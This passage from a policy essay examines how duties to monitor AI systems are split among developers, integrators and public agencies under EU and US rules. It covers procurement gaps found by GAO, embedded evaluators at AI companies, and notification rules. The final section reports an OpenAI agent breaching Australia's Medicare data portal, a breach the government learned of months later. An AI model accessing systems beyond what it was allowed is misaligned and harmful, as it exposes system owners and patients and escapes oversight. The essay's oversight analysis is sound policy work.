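Suppose an EU benefits agency buys its AI system from an integrator, which built it on a developer's language model. The integrator is the provider of the finished system. The table describes this arrangement with the postponed rules in force.

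| Monitoring task | Has the data | Has the skill | Has the authority | Has the duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | Agency and integrator | Integrator | Each over its own logs | Agency and integrator | The developer's own records may be out of reach |
| Check a random sample | Agency | Experienced caseworkers | Agency | Agency, following the instructions | The instructions may not mention sampling |
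| Notice a change to the model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Integrator | The agency may learn of it only from a rise in errors |
| Spot a fault shared by several agencies | Each agency has a part | Integrator | Integrator can request the cases | Integrator | Agencies may be unable to share them |
| Suspend the system | Agency | Agency | Agency | Agency | Too few staff may be available to do the work by hand |
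| Repair the model | Agency has the failed cases | Developer | Developer | Integrator | The integrator can't retrain a model it doesn't own |
| Tell claimants about a fault | Agency | Agency | Agency | Nobody under Article 26 | Claimants may not know they have grounds to appeal |

Checking samples and suspending the system are the only tasks for which one party has the data, skill, authority and duty. An agency should be able to start both without help. The worst mismatch is in repair, where the agency knows which people wrongly lost their payments, the integrator has the legal duty, and only the developer can change the model.

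The EU has tried to close part of this gap. Under the amended Article 25, a provider and the company that supplies its AI model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 regulation also allows fines for a breach. But the agency is not a party to that agreement, so it needs its own contract with the integrator to make sure it hears about changes to the model.

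Handing a problem from one organisation to the next also takes time. Suppose a new version wrongly stops 20 more people's payments each day than the old one did. The agency tells the integrator, the integrator tells the developer, and the repaired version comes back the same way. If each of these four handovers takes three days, they add 12 days and 240 wrongly stopped payments, not counting the repair itself. One-day handovers would reduce the number to 80. Suspending the system on the first day would avoid nearly all of them.

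On a classified network, the agency may be unable to send the failed cases to either company. The duties in the table would not apply to a system used only for national security, so the contract would have to assign even more of the monitoring duties.

### What the contracts left out

A US agency that wants a vendor's help with monitoring generally has to buy it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases and 44 contracts and agreements at four agencies and found several cases in which the agency had failed to secure what it needed.

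The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool that helps communities plan for natural disasters. To meet its deadlines, FEMA used an existing contract, which limited the AI terms it could add, so it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. A second FEMA tool assessed damage to buildings from aerial images. FEMA had not obtained the data rights it needed to share the results with other federal and state agencies. This would have made it harder for those agencies to check the results against what they saw on the ground.

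Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven, its target-detection programme, without well-defined requirements in order to get the technology quickly. They then found that they couldn't hold vendors to account for weekly deliverables. The agency is now adding performance measures before it awards follow-on contracts. A buyer that leaves an error limit out of a contract loses much of its power to make the vendor fix a system that exceeds it.

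Agencies sometimes get AI without asking for it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, acquired maintenance software that included a chatbot as an added feature. Nobody had written requirements for the chatbot. GAO warns that vendor-led purchases can leave out contract terms for AI, which increases the risk of problems such as drift.

A second OMB memorandum, M-25-22, addresses some of these failures. It directs agencies to set contract terms on data, intellectual property, privacy and testing, and to monitor performance over the life of the purchase. Agencies that evaluate a system independently should keep the test data from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the product to the test. The contracts GAO examined date from September 2018 to February 2025, before OMB issued the memorandum in April 2025, so they show why such terms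 are needed but not whether the guidance works.

For the benefits agency, the most useful terms would be:

- advance notice of every change to the model, with time to run the agency's own tests;
- access to the logs and the right to share failed cases with other agencies;
- a maximum error rate, measured on cases the agency chooses;
- a deadline for passing on incidents, including those at other customers;
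- the right to stay on the old version, or return to it, while the vendor repairs the new one.

A small agency may not have the bargaining power to get all of these terms from a large developer. GSA can negotiate for many agencies at once, and its contract for USAi, a government chatbot service, already limits vendors' access to what employees type. Vendors may charge more for stricter terms, but an agency shouldn't buy a high-risk system if it can't afford to monitor it.

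Agencies also need to share good contract terms, but none of the four required staff to record lessons from AI purchases. FEMA staff noticed that the damage tool did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but didn't document these problems. FEMA chose to keep the vendor for another 12 months, although it had retired the tool by February 2026. In the meantime, colleagues using the tool elsewhere might have had to rediscover the same fault. All four agencies agreed to GAO's recommendation that they collect and share such lessons.

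### Evaluators inside the companies

A model's developer often knows the most about its faults, but until recently outsiders saw little of what the developer knew. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

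OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators should be able to see problems that a test of the finished product would miss, such as a monitor that staff have switched off or a warning that managers ignored. They have data and skill, but comparing them to bank examiners overstates their authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can issue orders and fines. METR needs the agreement of the company it examines to get access, and its main power is to publish. Publishing is less effective if a delay keeps a warning secret until after a model's release.

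The evaluators also work with the developer, so they can't see whether a hospital has stopped reading its alerts or whether a benefits office gives reviewers 20 seconds per file. METR works inside both companies, which makes comparison easier, but a blind spot in its methods could affect both.

Six companies have since promised wider checks. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply. The commitments are voluntary, and a company can usually replace an auditor it finds too critical.

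The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers over some systems. It is generally the only enforcer when the same company builds a general-purpose model and the system based on it. It can order access to the system, inspect the premises, appoint independent auditors and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It does not have this role for medical devices or the other products in Annex I. For the benefits system in the table, a national authority would supervise the integrator, because a different company built the model.

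### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

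The portal's owner was neither a provider nor a deployer of the agent. It had not chosen the AI, signed a contract for it or appointed anyone to oversee it. Most monitoring rules are written as if the people who need a warning are customers or regulators, but the owner of a breached computer system may be neither.

Under Australia's privacy law, an organisation that suspects a serious breach of personal data it holds has up to 30 days to assess it, and must notify the regulator and the people affected if serious harm is likely. The duty therefore falls mainly on the organisation that holds the data, which can't assess a breach that only the AI company knows about.

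The EU's rules might not have produced a faster warning. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent may not be one. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office, a duty the European Commission (2025) left out of its draft guidance on Article 73. A breach with minor effects might not count as serious under either rule. Even if it did, the report would go to a regulator, and the portal's owner would depend on the regulator to pass it on.

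If the 15-day limit had applied and OpenAI had known about the breach by 30 June, it would have had to report by 15 July, and a warning on 1 September would have been 48 days late. If OpenAI discovered the breach only in September, it might have met the deadline. The failure would then have been in monitoring, because nobody had noticed what the agent did in June. A notification deadline that starts when a company learns of a breach does nothing to make it look for breaches, and can even reward it for not looking unless the law also requires monitoring.

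Delay can also destroy evidence. Between two and four months passed before the government knew. If the portal kept its access logs for only 60 days, its owner could no longer have checked what the agent had opened and would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

A better rule would require whoever first has good reason to suspect a breach to tell the owner of the affected system directly, within a day or two. The first message could just say which system was affected, what the agent did and when, and whom to call. The owner could then fix the vulnerability, save its logs and decide whether patients were at risk. The regulator should hear at about the same time, so that neither party can decide on its own that the matter is too small to report. The owner should tell patients once it knows whose data the agent reached, and a public announcement can wait until the vulnerability is fixed.

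Early warnings are worth sending even if companies object that they will often be wrong. Some will be, but a false alarm takes the owner a few hours to check, whereas an owner who gets no warning can't protect anyone. The EU already accepts incomplete first reports for this reason. On a classified network, the agency may have to warn the developer instead, because the agency can see the agent's actions and the developer can't. If the same agent is also used in hospitals, the agency needs a cleared contact at the developer and permission, arranged in advance, to describe the fault without revealing the secret task.
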